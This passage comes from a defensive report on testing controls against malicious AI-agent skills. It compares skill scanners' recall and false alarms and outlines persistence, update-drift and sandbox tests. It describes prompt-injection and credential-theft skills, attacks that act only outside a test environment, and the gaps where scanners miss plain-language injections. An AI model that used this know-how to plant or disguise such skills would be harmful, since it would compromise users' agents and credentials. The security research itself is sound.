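Two researchers checked 300 of the admitted samples, 100 for each vector, and agreed on every one. However, they could see the pipeline's own evidence, and they judged whether each skill was malicious and correctly labeled. Their agreement supports using the samples in scanner trials but does not show that the attacks succeed. A useful further check would be to run the pipeline's verification on benign skills and measure how often it falsely confirms an attack.

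### Benign look-alikes

A suite also needs harmless skills, including some that are hard to distinguish from malicious ones. A scanner may correctly approve a skill that formats dates but still mistake a password manager for a skill that steals passwords.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that difficult cases are common. Of the 762 skills that showed a warning sign when they ran, the reviewers confirmed only 157 as malicious. At least one reviewer was not convinced that the other 605, about four in five, were attacks.

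In the Snyk study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills fetch content from third parties, 8.7% have direct access to money, 7.6% modify system services and 7.1% handle credentials carelessly. A few of these are malicious, but most are probably just useful or badly written. A team could write one harmless skill of each type, then add harmless skills that install a helper program from its official source or upload files to a backup server the user chose.

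A suite should include both an honest security tool and a test skill that pretends to be one. An honest malware scanner may contain the strings and commands that other scanners look for, so it is likely to trigger a false alarm. OWASP also reports that some of the "scanner" skills on ClawHub were themselves malicious. With only one of them in the suite, a control could pass by trusting or distrusting everything that describes itself as security software.

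Guo and colleagues argue that their benign set of popular skills is the most demanding test for false alarms, because attackers most often impersonate such skills. Snyk's results suggest otherwise. Its detector for suspicious downloads flagged none of the top 100 skills on skills.sh, compared with 10.9% of all skills on ClawHub. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against comparing the two registries directly. But if popular skills are generally cleaner, a benign set of them will understate a scanner's false-positive rate on the obscure skills that employees also install.

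A team can make the best harmless look-alikes by removing the attack from its own malicious test skills and changing nothing else. For example, both versions of a calendar skill might read an access token and contact a server, but only the malicious version sends the token to an address that the calendar service doesn't own. A control that flags both versions is reacting to credential use, and one that flags neither has missed the theft.

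In MalSkillBench, the disguises for the generated samples (malicious skills that researchers built for a test set) come from SkillsMP, while the benign skills come from ClawHub, although Guo and colleagues call them "matched". A language model also wrote the malicious set, so the two sets may differ in style as well as in malice. A scanner that uses machine learning could then score well by detecting the style rather than the malice.

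### Effects in later sessions

Some attacks do their damage after the user has finished with the skill. One sample found in the wild and included in MalSkillBench, project-init, has a setup script that changes Claude Code's settings so that every new session fetches and runs the attacker's code, even if the user never invokes the skill again. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that change what the agent will do the next time it starts, without necessarily stealing data or installing a program.

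A test that ends with the session will miss most of this. Guo and colleagues stopped each run after six minutes, and Liu and colleagues after one. Such a run can record that a script wrote to a settings file, but not that a later session acted on what the script wrote.

Testing for persistence takes at least two sessions. The test skill could write a harmless instruction into the agent's memory file, telling the agent to add a particular word to its replies. The tester then closes the session, opens a new one, asks for something unrelated and looks for the word in the reply. Repeating the second session after uninstalling the skill would show whether the clean-up works. The tester should also check the memory file, because an agent may read the instruction and ignore it.

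OWASP also warns of skills that behave well in a test environment and attack only when they find a particular user, file or date. A team can imitate this with a test skill that stays quiet until a harmless condition holds, such as the presence of a file with a certain name. Its own sandbox should look as much like a normal machine as possible. (One of OWASP's code examples gets this wrong: it sets a variable that tells the skill it is running in a sandbox.)

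### Changes after approval

The Paperclip skills changed six days after they appeared on skills.sh. OWASP calls this problem "update drift", and its main recommendation is to pin each skill to a hash, a fingerprint of its exact contents, and refuse any version that doesn't match.

Pinning would have protected someone who installed a Paperclip skill on July 5 and later updated it. It would not have helped someone who first installed the skill on July 12, because the fingerprint would have matched the malicious version. Pinning also wouldn't cover content that a skill downloads while it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills, and 21% of the malicious ones they confirmed, depend on remote content that can control their behaviour.

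Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a skill from moltbook.com that runs every few hours and downloads its own instructions again whenever there is a new version. They don't call it an attack, but whoever controls that website could change the behaviour of every agent that uses the skill, without any review.

A suite should cover at least three kinds of change:

- **A new version in the registry.** The team publishes a clean test skill in a private registry, gets it approved, then publishes a version with a canary leak. It records whether the agent receives the new version and whether anything scans it first.
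- **An edit to the installed files.** OWASP describes agents that pick up a change to SKILL.md in the middle of a session, without a restart. The tester edits the installed copy and checks whether the agent follows the new text and whether an alert appears.
- **A change to remote content.** The skill reads a page on the team's own server, and the tester changes the page. The files in the skill folder stay the same, so pinning raises no alarm and only later controls can notice.

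For each change, the team should record how long it took someone to notice. A daily re-scan might catch a new version within 24 hours, but a skill that steals credentials only has to run once.

### Every platform in use

Guo and colleagues ran all their generated samples with a single agent, OpenCode. Many organisations use several agents, and OWASP warns that a skill can lose its protections when it moves from one to another. If a metadata field limits a skill to certain files or domains, a platform that doesn't support the field may silently ignore the limit.

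A malicious skill written for one agent platform often works on another. OWASP cites a Snyk demonstration in which the same malicious SKILL.md works on both Gemini CLI and OpenClaw. The same attackers have also published on both ClawHub and skills.sh, which did not share scanning results.

A team should install the same test skill on every agent its staff use and compare the results, but tests of persistence need a separate version for each platform. OWASP lists SOUL.md and MEMORY.md as the files to watch in OpenClaw and the settings file in Claude Code, so a skill that tries to change only SOUL.md tests very little in Claude Code. Teams should check the list of skill formats in the same OWASP document before using it, because it gives skill.json as Claude Code's format, while Anthropic's own skills use SKILL.md.

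### Comparison with the OWASP list

The *Agentic Skills Top 10* lists risks rather than attacks, and some of its entries, such as weak isolation, describe conditions that make an attack worse. No single test skill can cover an entry like that, but a team can use a skill to find out whether the condition exists. The table compares the ten entries with the MalSkillBench matrix and suggests a test for each.

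| OWASP entry | Severity | In the matrix? | A test to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | Critical | Yes | Samples from all three vectors |
| Supply chain compromise | Critical | Partly | A clean skill that installs a harmless, marked dependency |
| Over-privileged skills | High | No | A skill that tries to read a file its task doesn't need |
| Insecure metadata | High | No | A skill whose name is one letter away from an approved one |
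| Unsafe deserialization (a loader runs code hidden in data) | High | No | Metadata that would leave a harmless marker if the loader ran it |
| Weak isolation | High | Partly | A script that looks for a canary outside the sandbox |
| Update drift | Medium | No | The three changes after approval |
| Poor scanning | Medium | Partly | An attack in plain language, and a fake scanner |
| No governance | Medium | No | A request to list every machine that has the test skill |
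| Cross-platform reuse | Medium | No | The same skill on every agent in use |

The June 2026 version of OWASP's list rates update drift as only a medium risk. That version came out a month before the Paperclip campaign, and a team that relies on public registries might reasonably rank update drift higher.

The entry on poor scanning argues convincingly that a fixed rule can detect a download command in a script, but an attacker can ask the agent for the same download in countless ways. Some of the statistics behind the entry are less reliable. OWASP cites Snyk for the claim that simple pattern matching missed 13.4% of the skills with critical issues, but in the Snyk study, 13.4% is the share of all skills that had a critical issue.

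The list is best for finding subjects that the matrix leaves out, especially those that involve the organisation and not just the skill. It gives no guidance on how many tests each subject needs.

### How many test skills are enough

Suppose a control misses a fraction *p* of all attacks of a certain kind. (This miss rate is 1 minus the control's recall.) If a tester picks *n* of these attacks at random, the chance that the control catches all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When a control does catch all *n*, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any miss rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible:

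*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Tests, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A firewall that blocks all 10 test skills that try to leak a canary could still miss a quarter of such attacks. A single miss makes the upper bound on the miss rate much higher. OWASP describes a test in which a pattern-matching scanner caught three of four malicious samples, which is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 75%.

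MalSkillBench has 3,214 generated samples in 108 cells, or about 30 per cell. A scanner that catches every sample in an average cell could still miss up to 9.5% of attacks of that kind. But prompt injections that act on the machine, such as written instructions to steal credentials, average only about 13 samples per cell, which raises the bound to 21%. Prompt injections that act on the agent average about 52, which lowers it to 5.6%. The benchmark therefore has the fewest samples per cell for theft through plain instructions, which is also one of the attacks that a wild set leaves out.

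The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but they often aren't. Thirty copies of one fake prerequisite with different product names are closer to one test than to thirty, because a control that recognises the template will catch them all. The 569 wild samples from two accounts have the same problem. A team will get a better estimate if it varies the wording, disguise and method across its test skills and counts near-duplicates as one test.

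Running one skill 30 times measures only how consistently the control handles that skill, so it doesn't count as 30 tests. In the Island tests that Help Net Security describes, Claude Code relayed a malicious repository's installation steps in one run and refused to recommend the same repository in others.

To show a miss rate below 5% in every cell of the matrix, a team would have to run 6,372 different test skills (59 for each of the 108 cells) and catch all of them. Hardly any team will do that for its own deployment. Finding a serious gap takes far fewer tests than proving that there isn't one. If a control misses half of the attacks in a cell, five tests in that cell have a 97% chance of exposing the problem.

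A sensible plan is to start with a few varied skills for each vector and each type of behaviour, along with their benign twins, and look for gaps. The team can then focus mostly on the two or three attacks that would hurt it most. A company whose agents hold cloud credentials would learn more from 59 different attempts to steal those credentials than from one more sample in each of 59 cells.

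## How scanners perform on known malicious skills

Scanners are the easiest control for outsiders to test, because a trial needs only skill files and a reliable record of which ones are malicious. Several research groups ran such trials in 2026. No scanner combined high recall with few false alarms, except in tests by its own maker. Results for the same product also vary a lot between trials. One measured 2.5% recall for Cisco's scanner, and another measured 92.7%.

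### How a scanner reaches a verdict

A rule-based scanner searches a skill's files for patterns that its makers associate with attacks, such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. SkillsMetric, the scanner built by Chen and colleagues, turns such signs into a score from 0 to 100. It has five stages:

- **Pattern density** counts matches to more than 50 weighted text patterns and adjusts for the skill's length.
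- **Statistical anomaly** compares the content's randomness and similar measures with those of benign skills, which can expose encoded or encrypted code.
- **Dataflow** looks for a chain in which code reads a secret, transforms it and sends it out.
- **Import anomaly** looks for unusual combinations of code libraries.
- **Capability mismatch** compares what SKILL.md declares with what the code does.

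The dataflow stage has the most weight because the complete chains it looks for are rare in benign code. A skill gets bonus points if several stages find something, and a total of 25 or more counts as a detection. Chen and colleagues chose that threshold after scoring 138,133 real skills, 95% of which scored below 17.

VirusTotal relies on reputation. It passes a skill's files to about 70 antivirus engines and checks web addresses against services that track dangerous ones. This works well for known malware but not for harmful instructions in plain language.

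A model-based scanner asks a language model to judge a skill's instructions and scripts. The model can consider whether a weather tool has any reason to read SSH keys, which is hard to express as a fixed pattern. But the verdict depends on which model the scanner uses, and the attacker wrote the text being judged, which may mislead the model. Most of these scanners also run fixed rules.

*MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods more closely. Its scanner lists the sensitive operations in every file, links those that handle the same data, and then looks for harmful chains. In the paper's example, SKILL.md contains instructions for the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to it, and a script uploads it. The scanner can detect the theft only by connecting all three files.

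Every scanning method requires someone to decide how much evidence makes a skill malicious, and counting alerts is a poor way to do it. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) ran a large public collection of YARA rules (a standard format for matching text and byte patterns) on 140 skills. The rules raised an average of 106 alerts per benign skill and 60 per malicious skill.

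### The MalSkillBench trial

Guo and colleagues ran the largest comparison of skill scanners, testing 12 scanner configurations on their 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills.

| Scanner | Method | Recall | False positives | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | Rules and model | 98.4% | 937 | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a model | Rules and model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Model | 86.6% | 620 | 15.5% |
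| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 2,542 | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | Model | 44.6% | 1,215 | 30.4% |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 384 | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 | 2.1% |
| Sentry, rules only | Rules | 28.7% | 548 | 13.7% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% |
| Panguard | Rules | 18.6% | 229 | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 244 | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 858 | 21.5% |

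Adding a model raised recall from 28.7% to 98.4% for Sentry's scanner and from 35.6% to 92.7% for Cisco's. It also increased false alarms by 71% for Sentry's scanner and nearly quadrupled them for Cisco's. Guo and colleagues explain that models also flag benign skills that legitimately install helper programs, run shell commands or request access tokens.

In this trial, Skill Security Scan did worse than chance. It flagged benign skills about two and a half times as often as malicious ones, so the skills it flagged were less likely to be malicious than the ones it didn't flag.

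The table compares complete products, which differ in more than scanner design. Sentry ran with Claude Haiku 4.5, while Cisco and AI-Infra-Guard ran with GPT-5.4-mini, so Sentry's lead could come from its instructions to the model, the model itself, or both. GPT-5.4-mini also helped decide which generated samples to admit to the benchmark. That could favour the two scanners that use it, especially on prompt injection, where admission depended most on the model's judgement. This possible bias can't explain Sentry's lead, since Sentry used a different model.

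### Attacks that scanners miss

Most scanners do much worse when the attack is in the written instructions. Guo and colleagues give these recall figures by vector:

| Scanner | Code injection | Prompt injection | Mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco, with a model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

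Mixed attacks were surprisingly easy to detect, given that they are designed so that neither half looks fully malicious. This is probably because they still contain a download, a configuration file or a script that uses one. Cisco's rules caught 77.3% of the attacks in which the text prepares a downloaded file and a script runs it. Prompt injection may involve no such files or scripts, and Sentry's rules caught only 5.1% of the attacks that consisted of one to three added sentences.

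In Guo and colleagues' tests, the strongest detector, Sentry's full mode, caught 97.6% of prompt injections and more than 91% of the cases of every behaviour in the benchmark. These results don't support the claim in their abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection and on attacks against the agent's goals or instructions. That description fits the next two scanners better. For content manipulation, in which a skill makes the agent insert false or biased material into its answers, recall was 35.8% for AI-Infra-Guard and 32.1% for Cisco with a model.

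Content manipulation is hard for scanners to detect because benign skills also tell an agent what role to take and how to answer. A skill for writing product reviews might legitimately ask for an enthusiastic tone, so a malicious sentence can look ordinary.

An overall recall figure can hide a gap like this one. A company that uses AI-Infra-Guard to protect an agent that writes financial summaries should not expect the scanner to catch 86.6% of content-manipulation attacks, the kind that matter most to that company. It should write a batch of content-manipulation skills and measure the scanner's recall on them separately.

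### Tools made for packages or for prompts

Guo and colleagues tested 11 scanners for malicious software packages and filters for prompt injection, and found none that was usable by itself for skills. Many companies already own a tool of this kind and might hope to reuse it.

| Tool | Made for | Recall | False positives (of 4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-DT | Packages | 99.5% | 3,858 |
| OSSGadget | Packages | 97.3% | 3,587 |
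| Bandit4Mal | Packages | 36.2% | 242 |
| GuardDog | Packages | 15.4% | 49 |
| MalGuard-MLP | Packages | 15.1% | 4 |
| Attention Tracker | Prompts | 100.0% | 4,000 |
| DataSentinel | Prompts | 99.7% | 3,979 |
| NeMo Guardrails | Prompts | 96.0% | 3,478 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Prompts | 26.2% | 1,255 |
| MELON | Prompts | 14.4% | 59 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 12.9% | 6 |

A package scanner looks for dangerous code and suspicious dependencies, so it doesn't detect a harmful sentence. The prompt filters were trained or designed to separate hostile instructions from ordinary text, but a skill consists largely of instructions to a model, benign or not. Guo and colleagues also gave these filters the SKILL.md and all the scripts as one long text, though such filters usually check short prompts.

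Combining a package scanner with a prompt filter doesn't help much. If an alert from either tool is enough to flag a skill, several pairs reach 100% recall but also flag nearly every benign skill. Requiring both alerts eliminates false alarms for some pairs, but their recall falls to 5% or less. This is because each tool examines only its own half of the skill, and neither checks whether the code and instructions make sense together for the advertised task.

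The trial also shows how F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can mislead researchers, who often use it to rank scanners. Attention Tracker flagged all 7,944 skills, which makes it useless, yet its F1 was 66.4%. Snyk Agent Scan raised only 82 false alarms but scored 43.8%. Flagging everything scores well here because about half of the skills in the benchmark are malicious. In a real registry, where far fewer are, the same tool would have an F1 close to zero.

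### How the benign set may flatter VirusTotal

VirusTotal's count of four false positives is the most impressive result in the trial but also the least trustworthy. The benign skills were popular ones that had passed ClawHub's screening, which blocks downloads of any skill that VirusTotal judges malicious. A harmless skill that VirusTotal wrongly judged malicious would therefore have had little chance of becoming popular enough for Guo and colleagues to include it. The four they counted may be skills whose verdict changed later, or skills that ClawHub left available with a warning.

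Data from the registry suggest the effect is large. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, lists VirusTotal's results for 41,743 skills that ClawHub's overall review had rated clean. VirusTotal had marked 1,847 of them (4.4%) as suspicious or malicious, which is 44 times the rate in MalSkillBench.

The 4.4% isn't a proper false-positive rate either. Some of those skills may be malicious, since the "clean" rating comes from an automated review, and a stricter definition that ignored "suspicious" would lower the figure. But the review uses VirusTotal's result as an input, so a skill that VirusTotal flagged was less likely to be rated clean, which pushes the figure down. The 0.1% is best read as a minimum, and the rate on skills VirusTotal has never screened could be much higher. A fair test would use a company's own internal skills, which have never been through ClawHub.

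The same screening could also inflate the measured accuracy of other scanners that look for similar signs, though Sentry and Cisco still raised hundreds of false alarms.

*MaliciousSkillBench* left all 4,000 skills in this benign set out of its main benign pool, because it does not treat "no marketplace flagged it" as strong evidence that a skill is harmless. It also found duplicates among the malicious skills, so a scanner that recognises one much-copied skill gets credit for every copy. Removing exact copies and versions that differed only in formatting left 3,430 of the 3,944.

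### Rates for single types of attack

Chen and colleagues tested SkillsMetric on 266 malicious skills they built themselves, covering 16 types of attack, and on 2,000 benign ones. They report 93% detection for data exfiltration, 42% for prompt injection and 0% for host destruction (deleting a user's files or corrupting their permissions). These percentages are based on very few skills. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true detection rates that fit the result reasonably well.

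| Attack | Detected | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 26 of 28 | 93% | 77–99% |
| Running a remote script | 8 of 29 | 28% | 13–47% |
| Persistence | 7 of 11 | 64% | 31–89% |
| Prompt injection | 5 of 12 | 42% | 15–72% |
| Host destruction | 0 of 11 | 0% | 0–28% |
| Supply chain | 2 of 2 | 100% | 16–100% |

The counts are large enough to show that SkillsMetric detects data exfiltration better than remote scripts or prompt injection, but not whether it detects persistence better than prompt injection. The 100% for supply-chain attacks is almost meaningless. The intervals also apply to the attacks a team will face only if the samples resemble those attacks. Chen and colleagues made 199 of the 266 samples by inserting harmful code or text into real benign skills, and they acknowledge that a determined attacker would disguise an attack better.

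The scanner detected none of the host destruction samples, and the reason it missed them is more convincing than the count. The samples delete files with standard commands that any clean-up script might use. They contain nothing encoded, use no unusual library and send no data off the machine, so none of the five stages has anything to find. One could predict this result from the scanner's design alone.

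The prompt-injection figure is probably too high for the same reason. Chen and colleagues explain that the injections SkillsMetric caught contained blocks of code, which triggered the pattern stage. The scanner's recall on attacks written only in ordinary language could therefore be close to zero.

At the threshold of 25, overall precision was 63.4% in a single run on the full set but 89.4% in cross-validation, which repeats the test on different parts of the data. Recall was 62% both times, so these figures imply about 96 false alarms in the single run and around 20 across the cross-validation. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. The lower precision figure is safer to use.

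Chen and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring skills among the 138,133 real ones and found that most were legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and penetration-testing skills. A reviewer can therefore infer from a high score that a skill deals with dangerous things, but not whether it is meant to do harm.

### One scanner, several very different results

Cisco's scanner is open source and popular with researchers, so it has been through more trials than most. In Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?*, which introduces a benchmark of 5,520 cases called SkillTrustBench, it had good recall and a false-positive rate of 24%, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as its model. Other trials found the following:

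| Trial | Settings | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | With GPT-5.4-mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Default rules, one alert is enough | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | With Qwen3 8B, a small model | 85% | 67% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Rules only, high or critical alerts | 2.5% | 1.1% |

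The difference in alert thresholds probably explains most of the gap between the highest and lowest results for rules alone. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as malicious if it set off a single alert, and half of the benign skills in their test set had at least one. MaliciousSkillBench counted only alerts that Cisco's scanner rates high or critical. It also gave the scanner only the main instruction text, so the scanner could not find attacks in scripts.

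The choice of model matters as well. GPT-5.4-mini greatly increased recall in one trial, while a much smaller model appeared to make the scanner worse in another. (The second comparison isn't quite fair, because Truong-Le and colleagues used an alert count for the default mode and the scanner's own safe-or-unsafe verdict for the mode with a model.)

The samples differ too. MaliciousSkillBench's figures come from three sources that its researchers held out to test detectors on unfamiliar material. Most of the 839 malicious skills in those sources are ordinary skills that other researchers had inserted an attack into, and rules may easily miss them.

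The same test showed that detectors that learn from examples can mistake benign skills from unfamiliar sources for malicious ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the words in skills. When training and test skills came from the same mix of sources, it wrongly flagged 9.4% of the benign skills. On the three unfamiliar sources, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. It had evidently learned what benign skills look like in particular collections, so it flagged many that were written in other styles.

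A figure such as "Cisco's scanner has 92.7% recall" is incomplete without the mode, the model, the threshold and the files the scanner received. A team comparing its own result with a published one has to match all four. It should also record them for later tests, since an update may change any of them.

### Scanners tested by their own makers

The best results come from developers testing their own scanners. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* reports 99.7% recall and a 6.6% false-positive rate for the lab's own scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. Guo and colleagues tested AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4-mini and measured 86.6% recall and a 15.5% false-positive rate.

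Several things besides partiality could explain the gap. The models differ, and Tencent's launch post describes a newer test version of the scanner. The leaderboard also counts flags on suspicious skills as correct detections, so flagging a careless but honest skill raises recall. It covers only 556 of the 5,520 cases, and only 166 of those 556 are normal, so the 6.6% false-positive rate is 11 false alarms. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the same scanner had a false-positive rate of 18.67%, according to Tencent Zhuque Lab, so changing the model alone can nearly triple the false alarms.

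*MaliciousSkillBench* gives a clearer sign that scanners do better on familiar sources. SkillFortify, another scanner, had 25.3% recall and a 49.9% false-positive rate on the three unfamiliar sources. When one of those sources, a test set related to SkillFortify itself, was excluded, recall fell and the false-positive rate rose.

Wang and colleagues report that the scanner from their MalSkills project achieved an F1 of 93% and a false-positive rate of 5% on 200 real skills, better than the five existing scanners they tried. The F1 depended heavily on the model behind the scanner and fell to 76% with the weakest model.

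Truong-Le and colleagues built a system that also uses evidence from a sandbox run. It caught 85% of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of 60 benign ones. Because the benign sample was so small, the result is consistent with a true false-positive rate anywhere from 3% to 18%.

Their more useful finding comes from giving the same reasoning system different evidence:

| Evidence | Recall | False positives (of 60) |
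|---|---|---|
| The skill's files alone | 68% | 21 |
| Files and rule matches | 35% | 3 |
| Files and sandbox record | 79% | 5 |
| All three | 85% | 5 |

The sandbox record cut false alarms by three-quarters and raised recall. Some of this improvement may come from having a stronger model read the skill, rather than from watching the skill run. The agent in the sandbox was Claude Opus 4.8, and Truong-Le and colleagues had told it to skip unsafe actions and record why, so the sandbox record includes its opinion of the skill. An open model, Qwen3.5 122B, gave the final verdict. A test with Opus 4.8 as the judge and no sandbox would help to separate the two effects.

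### Three scanners on the whole of ClawHub

Benchmarks contain skills that somebody has already labelled. Koc and colleagues instead collected scanner results for the latest versions of 67,453 skills on ClawHub, as they stood on May 31, 2026. Each skill had gone through VirusTotal, a rule-based scan and SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA that looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. (A few per cent of the results were missing or out of date.)

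SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the rule-based scan 6.6%. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total, were flagged by all three.

For any two of the scanners, the skills that both flagged were at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged. The overlap was low partly because some scanners flagged far more skills than others. SkillSpector flagged over six times as many as VirusTotal, so their overlap would have been only 16% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did. The actual overlap was 9.4%. Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was between 0.045 and 0.082, so the scanners agreed only slightly more than they would by chance.

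The table of overlaps doesn't show which scanner is right. SkillSpector flagged 26,527 skills that the other two scanners didn't, and the table would be the same whether those were all missed threats or all false alarms. Even scanners that agree could be wrong, because scanners with similar rules can make the same mistake.

The scanners may not contradict each other, since they look for different things. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that copies meeting notes to local files with the user's own login token. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, and the registry rated it clean. Both ratings are defensible, because the skill has powerful access but openly explains what the access is for, and nothing suggests that its author means harm.

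This also explains why two studies got such different results for SkillSpector. Koc and colleagues found that it flagged 32.7% of the skills that ClawHub rated clean, counting any advisory that gave a skill a status of "suspicious" or worse. In the unfamiliar part of *MaliciousSkillBench*, it flagged only 0.6% of the benign skills and missed every malicious one. *MaliciousSkillBench* ran SkillSpector without a language model and counted a flag only when it recommended blocking the skill.

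ClawHub's verdicts can't be used to measure the scanners' accuracy. A language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, produced them after seeing the results of all three scanners, so a scanner that influenced a verdict will seem correct when compared with it. Koc and colleagues say that the verdicts are not ground truth.

Among the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector only 6.8%. The paper's conclusion from this, that the two tools specialise in different threats, deserves particular caution because 192 of the 206 skills had no SkillSpector result. SkillSpector flagged all 14 of the skills for which it did return a result. The 6.8% figure therefore mostly reflects missing data and provides almost no information about how well SkillSpector detects malware.

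Someone has to examine a sample of the disputed skills by hand to find out which scanner is right. Koc and colleagues suggest adding human labels to a later version of the dataset, focusing on cases where the scanners disagree. A team can do the same on a small scale by reading a sample of 50 skills that only one of its scanners flags.

### Blocking and reviewing when few skills are malicious

In a registry, a far smaller share of skills is malicious than in MalSkillBench, so the same scanner will have much lower precision there. If a fraction *b* of skills are malicious, and a scanner has recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*, then

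precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

Suppose that 1% of skills are malicious, so that 10,000 skills include 100 malicious ones. The rates that Guo and colleagues measured would then give these results:

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged | Precision | Malicious share of the skills it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | 98 | 2,319 | 4% | 1 in 4,700 |
| Cisco, with a model | 93 | 3,626 | 2% | 1 in 860 |
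| AI-Infra-Guard | 87 | 1,535 | 5% | 1 in 630 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 29 | 203 | 12% | 1 in 140 |
| VirusTotal | 22 | 10 | 69% | 1 in 130 |

Sentry has the best recall in the trial, but 24 of every 25 skills it flags would be harmless. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, the minimum share that Liu and colleagues found in two community registries, Sentry's precision drops below 1% and VirusTotal's to 26%.

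In a small comparison on ramimac.me, AI agents reviewed the five skills that each of eight scanners, running on rules alone, flagged most strongly. The agents judged that none of the 40 flags pointed to a malicious skill. They judged that 31 flags correctly identified a risky pattern with a legitimate purpose and that the other nine were mistaken.

Wang and colleagues ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and a manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, a precision of about 65%. At the 5% false-positive rate from their benchmark, it would have produced about 7,500 false alarms instead of 220. Perhaps the benign skills in the benchmark were unusually hard to judge. A benchmark's false-positive rate may be a poor guide to how much review work a real registry would require, and it can be too high or too low.

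Automatic blocking needs a low false-positive rate because nobody checks the decision before it takes effect. At Sentry's rate, a registry would reject nearly a quarter of harmless skills, and authors and users would soon demand an exception or a way around the scanner. VirusTotal looks much better suited, since on the MalSkillBench figures it would wrongly block one harmless skill in 1,000.

But that estimate depends on just four false alarms, so chance alone makes any precision from about 46% to 89% plausible at the same 1% share. If the real false-positive rate is closer to the 4.4% from ClawHub, VirusTotal's precision would be about 5%, hardly better than Sentry's.

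As the last column of the table shows, a skill for which VirusTotal reports "no threats found" is nearly as likely to be malicious as an unscanned one (1 in 130 compared with 1 in 100). A pass from Sentry is far more informative, provided that Sentry's recall remains as high on new attacks.

**Human review** can handle many more false alarms, though how many depends on the number of skills. If a registry received 500 new skills a day, Sentry would flag about 120 for review, of which five would be malicious. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 20 hours a day. A company that adopts 20 new skills a month would have about five to review, which would take less than an hour. For that company, Sentry's low precision would be a minor nuisance and much less serious than a missed attack.

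Chen and colleagues propose running SkillsMetric, a fast rule-based scanner, first and sending only the skills it flags to a model. SkillsMetric can score 142 skills a second, while a model reads about one. They estimate that this would cut the cost of model review to about a fiftieth. However, the model would never see an attack that SkillsMetric passes. SkillsMetric's recall was 62% at the threshold of 25, so the combined system would catch at most 62% of malicious skills, however good the model is. It would miss all 11 host-destruction samples. A company with only a few skills to check has little reason to accept that loss and can send every skill to the model.

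A sensible arrangement for most companies is to let a scanner with few false alarms block skills automatically and have a person review whatever a high-recall scanner flags. Before turning on automatic blocking, the team should run the first scanner on skills its staff already use and have checked. If it flags none of 300, its false-positive rate on similar skills is probably below 1%. If it flags 13 harmless ones, as a 4.4% rate would predict, a person should review its alerts too.

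## How agents behave when a malicious skill is already installed

Every skill scanner in the MalSkillBench trial missed some malicious skills, so a team should expect that one will eventually be installed. Whether the attack then succeeds depends partly on the agent, which may refuse to carry it out. Researchers study this by letting agents use malicious skills in a sandbox. They report attack success rates from under 1% to 96%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they count as success.

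### A sandbox run, step by step

The invoice skill from earlier has a script that reads a canary and tries to send it to the team's server. Testing an agent with the skill takes six steps.

1. **Start a fresh container.** It holds the agent, some made-up invoices and no real data. Kuang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRiskBench*, a benchmark of attacks on agents, destroy each container after a single run so that nothing one attack leaves behind can affect the next.
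2. **Install the skill.** The tester copies it into the folder where the agent looks for skills, bypassing the admission checks.
3. **Plant the canaries.** Each run gets its own fake keys, in the places where a thief would look, such as a credentials file.
4. **Give the agent an ordinary task.** "Sort these invoices by supplier" matches the skill's description and asks for nothing harmful, so any harm comes from the skill.
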